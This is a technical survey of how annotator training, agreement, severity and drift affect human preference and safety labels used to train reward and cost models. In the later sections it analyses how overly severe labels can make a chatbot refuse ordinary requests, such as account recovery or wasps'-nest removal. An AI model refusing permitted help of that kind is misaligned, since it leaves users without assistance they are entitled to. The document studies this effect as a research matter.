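For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues followed their screening test with onboarding, detailed instructions and a chat room. Their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, almost the same as the 72% in the summarisation project, even though the InstructGPT tasks were far more varied. The instructions for potentially harmful requests also changed between stages. Annotators producing training data were to put helpfulness first, while those doing the final evaluations were to put truthfulness and harmlessness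 first. An annotator who still followed the first instructions in the second stage would have judged these requests wrongly, and the same worked example would have needed a different label and rationale.

Anthropic gave the crowdworkers for its early assistant almost no training of this kind. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of responses. They reviewed the writing of the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept working with those they liked. They largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They later found that the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers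 only about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor.

| Project | Selection and training | Agreement with researchers | Agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Practice with the researchers' choices and reasons; minimum agreement | About 73% overall, 77% on one subset | 72% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screening test, onboarding and detailed instructions | Roughly 75% sought at screening | 72.6% |
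| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Spot checks of writing; own intuitions | About 63% | Not given |

If both choices are equally common, 63% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, and 73% to 0.46. The projects differed in almost everything besides training, so this difference may not be due to training. Summaries of one post have to cover the same facts, whereas two replies in an open conversation can be good in unrelated ways. The summarisation project also dropped annotators who disagreed with the researchers, which raises agreement by itself.

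The wording of the question can change agreement by nearly as much as the difference between these projects. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Agreement with the researchers also rose. An annotator who gives a single verdict must weigh safety against helpfulness, and two people who see the same faults may weigh them differently. Training could teach annotators a common weighting, but they don't need one when they judge the two separately.

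Anthropic's labels were still useful. The preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on them picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each of its three most confident mistakes, the choice was between an admission of not knowing and a detailed, sophisticated but misleading answer.

The crowdworkers' habits may have contributed to these mistakes. Bai and colleagues had told them that lying was not helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often chose responses with web links that did not work. The model could average out their scattered errors, but it could not correct the preference for confident answers that most of them shared. Annotator training can help most with shared errors, and an average agreement rate does not show how many of the errors are shared.

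### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

Recent reports describe more elaborate quality control but rarely state how closely annotators' labels matched an expert key. Several give an impressive figure that measures something else.

The Polish project described in *PLLuM* (2025) comes closest to the full procedure of examples, practice, feedback and a pass mark. The 70 applicants had to rate responses, correct flawed ones, write better answers and justify low ratings. Those selected then rated and ranked 100 samples that already had expert labels. Each received a report on their own mistakes, and group sessions covered unclear guidelines and unusual cases. Only people who agreed with the experts often enough could start the real annotation work, which produced 57,374 preference pairs.

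The project also sent sensitive prompts only to staff with extra training in ethics and safety. It says this recruitment and training laid the foundation for high agreement, but it gives no figure with the claim and had no untrained group for comparison. Annotators could also discard up to 40% of the ranking tasks if they found them too ambiguous or time-consuming. Discarding these tasks is a sensible way to avoid arbitrary labels, but it removes many of the cases where training would make the most difference.

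Other projects test annotators without teaching them. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that scores images, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs of images, with what the paper calls an 80% convergence rate. Annotators had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. Someone guessing would pass about once in 170 attempts, so the test keeps out most people who aren't trying, but it is less good at separating fair judges from good ones. An annotator who matches the artists on 70% of pairs would pass about 24% of the time, and one who matches them on 80% would fail more than a third of the time.

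The image project then collected 9 to 19 votes on each pair and kept only the pairs where confidence in the result was above 95%. Most projects that collect preference data cannot pay for so many votes, and the filter again leaves out the pairs people disagree on.

NVIDIA's language data shows how strongly filtering affects agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators from Scale AI compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale from −3 to 3, without a zero, and explain their choice. The guidelines included examples. The researchers measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

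| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 |
| The three most similar labels for each pair, without the most disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, also without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

The procedure selects labels because they are similar, which guarantees that they will agree. The annotators themselves did not become any more consistent between the first row and the last. If five people give a pair −3, 1, 1, 2 and 3, the procedure keeps 1, 1 and 2 and discards the other two, including the −3 from the person who strongly preferred the other response. The cleaned data may well be better for training, and the reward model that NVIDIA built from it led a public ranking in October 2024. But the annotators' own agreement was 0.489, which is only moderate, even with experienced contractors and worked examples.

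High agreement can also reflect easy comparisons. *TaP* (2025), which uses language models to produce preference data, reports that human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair came from different language models, and a large difference in quality would make the choice easier. Agreement between people and language models on the same task reached 90.33% at best, and the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. None of these figures measures agreement with an expert key. Language models may share tendencies, just as colleagues do, so their agreement is no better evidence of accuracy than agreement among people.

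### The missing experiment on preference labels

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to train with or without worked examples and then scored their preference labels against an expert key. The best evidence that such training works for preferences is therefore indirect. It comes from harm-like labels in Budak and colleagues' study, from other kinds of annotation, and from psychologists' tests of frame-of-reference training on workplace ratings.

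The experiment would be fairly easy to design. All applicants would read the instructions. One group would do nothing more, a second would practise on pairs without feedback, and a third would practise and see the correct choice and its rationale after each answer. Everyone, including those who did badly in practice, would then judge the same new pairs. Several experts would label these pairs independently before discussing their disagreements, so the researchers could report accuracy separately for clear and disputed cases.

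The number of annotators required may be one reason developers have not run this experiment. Suppose untrained annotators match the key on about 75% of pairs, with a standard deviation of five points between individuals, and each judges 50 pairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point improvement, the experiment would need about 60 people in each group. OpenAI hired only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. A crowdsourcing platform could easily supply 180 people, enough for three groups, and Budak and colleagues recruited nearly four times as many for $2.50 each.

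## Whether training makes annotators equally severe

Annotators can all become more accurate and still differ in severity as much as before. Suppose three annotators label the same 100 responses, 50 of them harmful, before and after a course of worked examples:

| Annotator | Harmful missed, before | Harmless flagged, before | Harmful missed, after | Harmless flagged, after | Total flagged, both times |
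|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 12 | 32 | 4 | 24 | 70 |
| Neutral | 22 | 22 | 14 | 14 | 50 |
| Lenient | 32 | 12 | 24 | 4 | 30 |

Each annotator makes 44 mistakes before the course and 28 after it, so accuracy rises from 56% to 72% for all three. A developer who looked only at accuracy would judge them equally good, even though the severe annotator still flags more than twice as many responses as the lenient one.

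The remaining difference can look larger or smaller depending on the unit. The gap between the severe and lenient annotators is 40 flagged responses both before and after the course. Measured by the criterion from signal detection theory, the gap grows from 1.06 to 1.35, because that scale expresses an annotator's standard relative to the noise in her judgements, and the course reduced the noise. Logits in the many-facet Rasch model work in the same way, so researchers can find a wider spread of severity in logits after training even when the labels differ no more than before.

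### Evidence from language tests

The longest record of severity estimates before and after training comes from examiners who mark essays and spoken answers. Eckes, who studied examiners for a German language test, cites an analysis in which examiners accounted for an average of 49% of the variance in ratings that required inference, such as ratings of overall achievement. That figure includes examiners' reactions to particular candidates as well as their general severity.

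Language testers commonly conclude that training makes each examiner more consistent but does not make examiners equally severe. Two studies from the 1990s did much to establish this view. Lumley and McNamara (1995) followed examiners for a health professionals' speaking test through two training sessions 18 months apart and a later administration of the test. The examiners still differed markedly in severity after training.

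Weigle (1998) had 16 examiners, eight experienced and eight new, score essays from a university placement test before and after training. Before training, the new examiners were more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. After training, most examiners were more consistent and the two groups were closer together, but individuals still differed significantly in severity. Weigle concluded that training is better at making each examiner's scoring predictable than at getting examiners to give the same scores.

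Her results support the common conclusion less firmly than its wording suggests. The gap between new and experienced examiners shrank, so training removed some of the difference in severity. A significant difference after training shows only that the examiners were not all equally severe. Once examiners become more consistent, chance explains less of the difference between them, so a smaller gap can be statistically significant.

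A later study comes closer to the pattern in the invented panel. For his 2014 dissertation, later published in shorter form as *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (2016), Davis asked 20 English teachers to score spoken answers once before training and three times afterwards. Training brought their scores closer to the reference scores but changed their severity little. However, the teachers' severity already met the usual standard for working language tests before training, so there was little to correct.

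The most accurate teachers looked back at the example answers more often and took longer to decide. Examples may help most when people can consult them during the work, or careful people may just be more accurate and also more likely to check the examples and take their time.

*Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency* adds evidence on consistency from 11 primary school teachers and 220 assessments. The researchers analysed the teachers' severity separately from the order in which they ranked pupils. The rankings became more consistent after training. The study had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

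*Re-training writing raters online* provides the clearest evidence against the common conclusion that training makes raters more consistent but does little to reduce differences in severity. It compares online and face-to-face retraining. Both brought examiners closer together in severity, the online version slightly more so. Both groups were already consistent before retraining. Afterwards the online group may have become slightly more consistent, while the face-to-face group's scores varied slightly more.

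These results could be consistent if training mostly improves whatever is weakest. New examiners are inconsistent and have to learn what the criteria mean. People who already know the test apply it consistently, so training would mainly correct how strictly they apply it. This explanation is speculative, because the studies also differed in their tests, scales and courses.

Eckes quotes McNamara's 1996 argument that training should aim for self-consistency and that testers should accept stable differences in severity. A statistical model can then adjust for those differences. This approach is sensible for an examination board that already has the model and enough shared scripts to link its examiners. A developer who trains a reward model on unadjusted labels benefits from the annotators' consistency, but their differences in severity remain in the training data.

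### Telling examiners about their own severity

Group training gives everyone the same advice, even though severe and lenient raters need opposite corrections. Wigglesworth (1993), in *Exploring bias analysis as a tool for improving rater consistency*, gave individual feedback to examiners of an oral English test that had live and recorded versions. She analysed how each examiner's severity varied between the two versions and between the scoring criteria, showed the examiner the results, and repeated the analysis when the test was given again later.

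This feedback was more specific than telling an examiner that she is severe. An examiner who learns that she is harsh only about grammar in recorded interviews can correct that one habit. If she is told only that her marks are low, she may raise all of them and become too lenient about everything else.

It is hard to tell whether feedback worked without a control group that gets none. Extreme severity estimates are usually partly due to chance. If an examiner's real severity is 0.5 logits and an unlucky set of scripts makes it look like 0.9, her next estimate will probably be lower even if she ignores the feedback.

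Elder, Knoch, Barkhuizen and von Randow (2005) gave individual feedback to examiners of students' academic writing and reported positive results. In a later study, the same researchers found that examiners varied considerably in how receptive they were to training. If severe examiners respond and lenient ones don't, the group's average severity changes, but some of the differences between examiners remain. If only some of the severe examiners respond, their scores move away from those of the other severe examiners.

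The choice of outcome can also hide how feedback affected severity. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* compares one round of feedback with three, and feedback about accuracy with feedback about consistency. The outcome was the absolute difference between an examiner's mark and a reference mark. An examiner who marks every script two points too low therefore does as badly as one who marks half the scripts two points too high and the rest two points too low. The average signed difference distinguishes them, because it is −2 for the first examiner and 0 for the second.

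Frequent feedback also needs a supply of responses with trusted scores. *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy* proposes collecting these during ordinary scoring. A program picks some responses, and several examiners score them and explain their scores. The other examiners then score the same responses and immediately see a summary. In two experiments, newly trained examiners received feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. The feedback was either a written explanation of the correct score or a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses.

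An annotation project could also use this method to estimate severity, because the shared responses would link the annotators. It would have to record each annotator's score before showing her the feedback. One risk is that the examiners who score first set the standard for everyone else, so if they are lenient, the feedback will make the others more lenient too.

### Why career scorers differ less

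Large testing companies seem to have less trouble with severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite a 2019 study by Nieto and Casabianca as evidence that large rater effects are not common among the people who mark such tests, who are highly trained and in many cases career scorers. Eckes cites other work in which groups of examiners still differed in severity over three years. Both findings can be true, because a difference can last for years without being large.

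Selection can produce this result even if training changes nobody's severity. Suppose applicants' severities follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits, and a company rejects everyone more than 0.8 logits from the average. This removes about a third of the applicants and reduces the standard deviation among the rest to about 0.43 logits.

Selection continues after hiring, because supervisors can compare scorers' marks with known scores, retrain those who stray and dismiss those who don't improve. Career scorers have had years of such correction, and colleagues who disliked the standard have had time to leave. A study of career scorers is therefore poor evidence about the effect of a single training course.

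Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish add that a few erratic scorers matter little in a large pool that mostly agrees on the standard. Annotation teams are often smaller, less well trained and less motivated, so a few unusual people can noticeably affect the labels. Even in OpenAI's summarisation project, which used practice, feedback and dismissals, annotators were not equally severe. Of the 15 whose quality scores Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed, three were consistently lenient, three were mostly severe, and most of the others were close to average.

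### Drift

Annotators may become stricter or more lenient over an afternoon or several weeks. Researchers call this drift, and estimates of severity from a single occasion don't account for it. Drift can undo the effect of training, or make annotators similarly severe after training has failed to.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated examiners' severity in five successive periods while they scored essays from California's Golden State Examination. The researchers sent feedback to table leaders, who interpreted it and passed it on to the examiners. Over the five periods, the examiners' severity drifted towards the mean, so the spread narrowed.

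Annotators' mean severity can shift even as they drift towards it. Bonk and Ockey (2003) found that experienced examiners who returned to a test tended to become more severe as well as more consistent. If every annotator becomes half a logit more severe between January and March, the gaps between them stay the same, and a model that measures each annotator's severity only relative to the others' will show the change as a drop in response quality. A project can detect such a change by mixing January responses into the March batches and checking whether they now receive less favourable labels.

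The simplest way to model drift is to give each annotator a separate severity for each period:

log-odds of "safe" = item quality − question difficulty − annotator's severity in period t

With few labels per period, these estimates will jump around by chance. Uto (2022) links them by treating each period's severity as the previous one plus a change:

severity in period t = severity in period t − 1 + change

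The model then reports a large change only when the labels give good evidence for one.

Severity can also shift from one item to the next, because people compare a response with the one they have just seen. Mignemi and colleagues model this separately from gradual changes over a session. In simplified form:

severity on this item = usual severity + k × quality of the previous item

where k differs between annotators. If k is positive, a harmful item makes the next one look better by comparison. Suppose k is 0.3 and an annotator of average severity reaches a borderline response, which she would normally flag half of the time. After a clearly harmful item, three logits below the midpoint, her severity falls by 0.9 and she flags the response only 29% of the time. After a clearly harmless item, three logits above the midpoint, she flags it 71% of the time. Showing items in a different random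 order to each annotator spreads these effects across the dataset. If one annotator's queue contains much more harmful material than the others', she may look lenient because of what she was given.

#### Labelling the same posts twice

The best evidence on the stability of hate speech labels comes from asking people to label the same posts again. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) gave bilingual crowdworkers 96 posts, half in English and half in German, and repeated the task two to eight weeks later. Half of the posts appeared in the other language the second time. The instructions contained a short definition, one hateful example and one harmless example.

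The 22 people who passed all the attention checks gave the same answer as before 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Changing the language made no clear difference, and agreement did not seem to fall further as the interval grew beyond two weeks. The majority's answer was more stable and stayed the same on 88.4% of posts. Abercrombie and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier project in which closely supervised experts relabelled abusive language and reached a kappa of 0.89.

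Individuals ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest figure is far below chance, so a change of opinion alone probably doesn't explain it. The researchers had shuffled the order of the answer options, and this annotator may have misread them in one round. Without that person, the average would be about 77%.

The average self-agreement of 74.5% is what one would expect if each annotator had a usual answer to every post and gave it 85% of the time. If all annotators had the same usual answers, two different people would also agree about 74.5% of the time, but they agreed 64.2% of the time. By this rough calculation, the gap of about ten points comes from lasting differences between people, such as severity and values, while much of the other disagreement comes from each person's own inconsistency.

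Abercrombie and colleagues published all the labels but analysed how often answers changed, not in which direction, so the result does not show that anyone became more severe. The average annotator changed her answer on about 24 of the 96 posts. If 12 answers changed from "hateful" to "not hateful" and 12 the other way, her severity stayed the same. If 18 changed to "hateful" and six to "not hateful", she flagged 12 more posts the second time.

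### Screen layout and question order

Annotators who have had identical training can still apply a different standard because of the screen in front of them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers to five versions of a task. All of them read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech and offensive language and included examples of tweets with either, both or neither. They could reopen the definitions at any time. Each person then labelled up to 50 tweets from the same set of 3,000, with these results:

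| Layout | Called offensive | Called hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

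The single screen produced the fewest flags of both kinds. Annotators could tick either box or both, and some may have ticked one and moved on, whereas separate screens require a decision on each question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common layout, because it needs the fewest clicks.

The log-odds of a flag differ by about 0.3 logits between the lowest and highest rates of hate speech. That is roughly a third of the gap between an average annotator and one who flags borderline items 73% of the time. The difference may be larger on individual tweets, because averaging over very different tweets makes it look smaller.

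The smaller differences in the table are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that asking about hate speech on the second screen significantly lowered the rate from 29.6% to 28.2%, with a t-value of 5.93. That t-value is hard to reconcile with a difference of 1.4 points. If people's personal flagging rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, two groups of about 180 people will typically differ by 1.6 points by chance alone. The 6.7-point gap between 26.8% and 33.5% is about four times that size. An earlier experiment by Beck and others (2022), which Kern and colleagues cite, found a larger effect of order. Its annotators called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

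Kern and colleagues also compared the most common label for each tweet across layouts. Alpha ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. These values are low partly because each label came from only three annotators, and two groups of three would often disagree even on identical screens.

The layouts also affected the classifiers trained on the labels. For offensive language, the classifier trained on single-screen labels agreed less with the other four classifiers (alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four did with one another (0.86 to 0.90).

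The experiment compared the average severity of groups, so it provides little evidence about whether a layout makes individual annotators more alike. But a developer who buys labels from two vendors can mistake a difference in layout for a difference between annotators. If one vendor shows both questions together and the other separates them, the second vendor's annotators will seem more severe, and retraining them would not address the cause.

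### Results that may apply to crowdworkers

Kern and colleagues' results apply most directly to short-term crowdwork, because they studied crowdworkers and used a tutorial typical of such projects. The low stability that Abercrombie and colleagues found probably applies there too, at least where annotators get only a definition and a couple of examples. Contractors with long training and close supervision may be steadier, as the experts in the earlier project were.

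Differences in severity probably survive training among crowdworkers too, since they usually train for minutes and start with more varied ideas of the task than language teachers do. But they may not gain as much consistency as examiners, who learn a detailed scale and then use it for hours. Budak and colleagues' practice posts made crowdworkers more likely to call posts uncivil, but a shift in the average doesn't show whether severe and lenient workers moved closer together.

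*The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* gives some reason to expect that training can make annotators more equally severe. Eighty-two untrained people judged 112 recordings from an English test, and about 20% of the variance in their scores came partly from their backgrounds and attitudes, especially whether they were native English speakers. Brief online training greatly reduced the influence of these factors among a subsample of the most severe and most lenient people. The researchers claim only a short-term benefit, which would be enough for a crowdworker who stays for an hour. But judging someone's English probably provokes less moral disagreement than judging harm, so the same training might achieve less on safety labels.

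Newly recruited crowd workers are unlikely to be as similar in severity as career scorers, because they have not been through years of monitoring. People who leave after one batch are also unlikely to drift gradually towards the mean, but the group's severity can change from week to week as different people turn up. Tiredness and the order of the items can still affect the severity of someone who works for only an hour.

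Individual feedback on severity suits contractors better than crowdworkers because it takes many labels to estimate one person's severity. For yes/no labels on items of known quality,

standard error of severity = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over the items)

where p is the chance that she flags each item. With 50 borderline items, the standard error is about 0.28 logits, good enough to identify someone who is a full logit from the average. With 50 clear items, which she flags either 5% or 95% of the time, it is about 0.65, and a severe annotator could easily look typical. By the time a project knew enough to advise most crowdworkers, they would have finished the work.

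## How differences in severity enter reward-model data

Training rarely makes annotators equally severe, so most projects collect labels from people with different standards. How much this matters depends on how the project turns labels into training data. When one annotator compares two responses, her severity usually doesn't affect the result. It does affect the data when a project combines scores or flags from different people, or when severe annotators give more weight to harm than lenient ones do.

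### Why a constant severity cancels

Suppose that annotator j judges the quality q of each response correctly and then subtracts her severity, s_j:

score_j(A) = q(A) − s_j

score_j(B) = q(B) − s_j

If she compares the two responses herself, only the difference matters:

score_j(A) − score_j(B) = q(A) − s_j − q(B) + s_j = q(A) − q(B)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(q(A) − q(B)), whatever her severity. An annotator who would score the responses 5 and 4 is as likely to choose A as one who would score them 3 and 2. With enough comparisons, a very severe group and a very lenient one would train the same reward model.

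Severity that varies by prompt cancels too. An annotator may take two extra points off every answer to a medical question, but both responses in a pair lose those two points. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward gives an equivalent reward.

Rasch models have a similar property, called invariance, which means that the comparison of two items does not depend on who rated them. Sachdeva and Boudol stress that this approach requires the data to fit the model. Here, the data fit only if the annotator takes the same amount off both responses and has room on the scale to do so. Suppose an annotator using a scale of 1 to 5 is two points too severe, and two responses deserve a 3 and a 2. She would lower them to 1 and 0, but the scale stops at 1, so she gives both a 1 and the difference between them is lost.

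### Pairs made from different people's scores

Some projects collect a score for each response and build the pairs later. If annotator j scored A and annotator k scored B, the severities no longer cancel:

score_j(A) − score_k(B) = q(A) − q(B) − (s_j − s_k)

Suppose response A should score 5.0 and response B 4.5. If A goes to an annotator who is one point too severe and B to one of average severity, the scores are 4.0 and 4.5. The training data then list B, the worse response, as the chosen one, with no sign of the mistake.

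A pair reverses whenever the difference in severity exceeds the gap in quality, so close pairs reverse most often. The table shows how often this happens if severity is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, responses are assigned to annotators at random, and different annotators score the two responses.

| Gap in quality | Reversed, one annotator per response | Reversed, average of three per response |
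|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 27% |
| 1 point | 24% | 11% |
| 2 points | 8% | 1% |

Severity does not reverse any of these pairs if the same person scores both responses, or if a single language model scores everything.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that in early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained less well on pairs derived from scores than on direct preferences. Severity was probably not the cause, because the same annotators had scored both responses and a constant severity would have cancelled out. The researchers suspect that people approach scoring and comparing responses differently, and that a five-point scale hides small preferences. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

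### Reward models trained on scores

A reward model can also learn to predict the scores themselves. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model outputs one number for each quality, and its loss is the squared difference between those numbers and the annotators' ratings.

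Squared error pulls each prediction towards an average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward model, the prediction for a response is the mean of what annotators would give it. In the notation above:

predicted score = q − average severity of the annotators

If the average severity of a response's annotators is the same for every response, all the rewards are too low by the same amount and their order stays correct. In practice only a few people rate each response, so the average varies. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across annotators and three of them rate each response, their average severity has a standard deviation of about 0.29 points across responses. That is nearly a quarter of the 1.27-point standard deviation of HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores.

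HelpSteer2 reduces the effect of differences in severity by having annotators rate both responses to a prompt one after the other. The researchers chose this design so that the ratings would reflect how much better one response was than the other, but it also means that a severe group lowers both scores together.

A shift shared by all responses to a prompt should not change the language model's behaviour either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal end point of training with a drift penalty. Written with β as the penalty's weight, it is

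probability after training ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Lowering every reward for a prompt by half a point doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. The shift does matter if a developer compares rewards across prompts, for instance by keeping only responses that score above 3 for further training. Prompts that went to severe annotators would then lose more of their responses.

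Standard tests can miss this problem. RewardBench, a public benchmark, checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score, so a shift shared by both scores does not affect the result. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained only on helpfulness scores got 93.0 on this benchmark, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model got 91.5. Training on scores can work well, but the benchmark does not test whether scores for different prompts are comparable.

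Filtering can also hide severity. HelpSteer2 kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed most, as did the preference data that followed it. If those three came from severe annotators, filtering removed the evidence that others disagreed.

### Safety flags and the cost model

An annotator's severity affects safe/unsafe flags even if she labels every response, because she judges each one against a fixed threshold. *Safe RLHF* illustrates the difference between flags and comparisons because its training data contain both. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

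The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second network, the cost model, on the harmlessness data. The cost model gives each response a cost, C, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Its loss has a part for the ranking and a part for the flags:

ranking loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful))

flag loss = −log σ(C) for a flagged response, −log σ(−C) for an unflagged one

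*Safe RLHF* interprets the flag loss as a Bradley-Terry comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. A severe annotator judges both real responses more harshly, so her severity cancels in the ranking. But she never judges the imaginary one, and her severity stays in the flag:

P(annotator j flags the response) = σ(C + s_j)

If the whole group is one logit too severe, it flags a truly borderline response 73% of the time, and the cost model learns a cost of 1 instead of 0. The rankings do not correct this, because adding one to every cost leaves all the differences unchanged.

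Average severity moves the line, but annotators can also vary around that average, which compresses the scale. Suppose the average is right, but half of the annotators are one logit too severe and half are one logit too lenient. Borderline responses still have a cost of 0. If a response has a true cost of 2, 95% of the severe half and 73% of the lenient half flag it. That is 84% overall, which corresponds to a cost of only 1.67.

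During reinforcement learning, the researchers maximised reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, and training gave harm more weight whenever the cost exceeded that limit. If every cost is one point too high, the language model has to be safer than the developer intended, which it can easily achieve by refusing more often. A developer who knew the size of the error could change the limit to compensate, but one limit cannot correct errors that differ between topics. The researchers lowered the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two, but for other reasons.

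Screening can miss annotators who are too severe. The project's annotators had to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers, and 70 of about 200 candidates passed. If a test contains only clear cases, three logits from the midpoint, an annotator who is one logit too severe gets about 93% right, compared with about 95% for the average annotator, and will often pass.

According to *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's responses on a test set, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training. This is strong evidence that the model learned to satisfy their standard. Because the result was measured with the crowdworkers' own labels, it is little help in judging whether that standard was too strict or too lenient. A later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), uses the same kind of flags to train its cost model and has the same weakness.

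### Ties and stated strengths

When annotators also state how strongly they prefer a response, each needs a personal standard for separating "better" from "slightly better". This standard differs from severity, since someone who gives low scores may still describe small differences as large. But it causes a similar problem, because its effects do not cancel out when the project combines labels.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes coding "better" as 1, "slightly better" as 0.75 and "same" as 0.5, with 0.25 and 0 for the opposite preferences. The method assumes that the average code equals the share of people who would prefer the first response. If that share is 75%, the rewards should differ by log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10.

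Suppose all annotators agree that one response is modestly better than another. If they all call it "slightly better", the reward model learns the correct gap of 1.10. If half of them call it "better", the average code rises to 0.875 and the model learns a gap of 1.95. If a cautious group calls it a tie, the model learns no gap from their labels. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a common meaning, though people may be poor at guessing what others prefer.

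According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3 but trained only on pairs labeled "significantly better" or "better". An annotator who reserves those labels for large differences therefore contributes fewer training pairs than a less cautious colleague with the same preferences.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared three Bradley-Terry losses. The most successful multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the annotators' preference, from 1 to 3, so a pair rated "much better" counted three times as much as one rated "slightly better". The researchers averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, which reduces the influence of one annotator's habits but not of habits that most annotators share.

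Their annotators could also answer "neither response is valid" if both were too bad to compare, and the project excluded those answers. A severe annotator will reject more pairs, so the remaining comparisons of poor responses come disproportionately from lenient annotators.

Preference strength can still be informative within one person's labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that people often answer faster when their preference is strong. Some people are always fast, so the method compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from a single annotator.

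### Uneven assignment

Random assignment spreads severe annotators evenly across the data. If they instead rate more of the responses on one topic or from one model, the reward model can learn to score those responses too low.

Suppose two language models, X and Y, both write responses worth 4 points. Annotators who are one point too severe rate 20% of X's responses and 80% of Y's, and accurate annotators rate the rest. X's responses average 3.8 points and Y's average 3.2. If Y uses more bullet points than X, a reward model trained on these scores may learn to score responses lower for having bullet points.

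The same can happen with topics. A company might send all computer security questions to a strict team of specialists. Even if the specialists differ from other annotators only in flagging more borderline responses, the cost model may learn to treat words such as "password" as signs of harm, and the finished chatbot may refuse to help someone recover an account. Collecting ten times as many labels the same way would reinforce the wrong pattern in the reward model.

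Direct comparisons largely avoid this problem if each annotator's severity is constant, because the same person judges both responses. HelpSteer2 is partly protected in this way, since the same people rated both responses to a prompt and the two always came from different sources. HelpSteer2 also sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics across the batches sent to the vendor, so no batch should have been mainly about one subject.

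HelpSteer2 would be harder to check afterwards for differences in annotator severity. Wang and colleagues say that individual annotators rarely rated the same sets of responses, so the linkage between annotators is weak.

### Severity as the weight on harm

Comparisons lose their protection if an annotator is harsher on risky responses than on safe ones. Suppose each annotator values a response as follows:

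value = helpfulness − w × risk

where w is the weight she puts on harm. A user asks how to remove a wasps' nest from a shed. One response explains how to do it and mentions the danger of stings. The other refuses and recommends a pest controller. If the answer is two points more helpful and one point riskier, it leads the refusal by

lead = 2 − w

An annotator with a risk weight of 1 scores the answer one point above the other response and prefers it 73% of the time. An annotator with a risk weight of 3 scores it one point below and prefers it 27% of the time. They agree about how helpful and how risky the answer is, but usually choose different responses. If they were comparing two harmless recipes, the risk term would be zero and their weights would make no difference.

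If 70% of the annotators are severe, the answer wins

0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 ≈ 41%

of the comparisons. The log-odds are about −0.37, so a reward model trained on these choices gives the answer 0.37 points less than the refusal. With 70% lenient annotators, the answer would win 59% of the time and lead by 0.37. The mix of annotators alone decides which response gets the higher reward.

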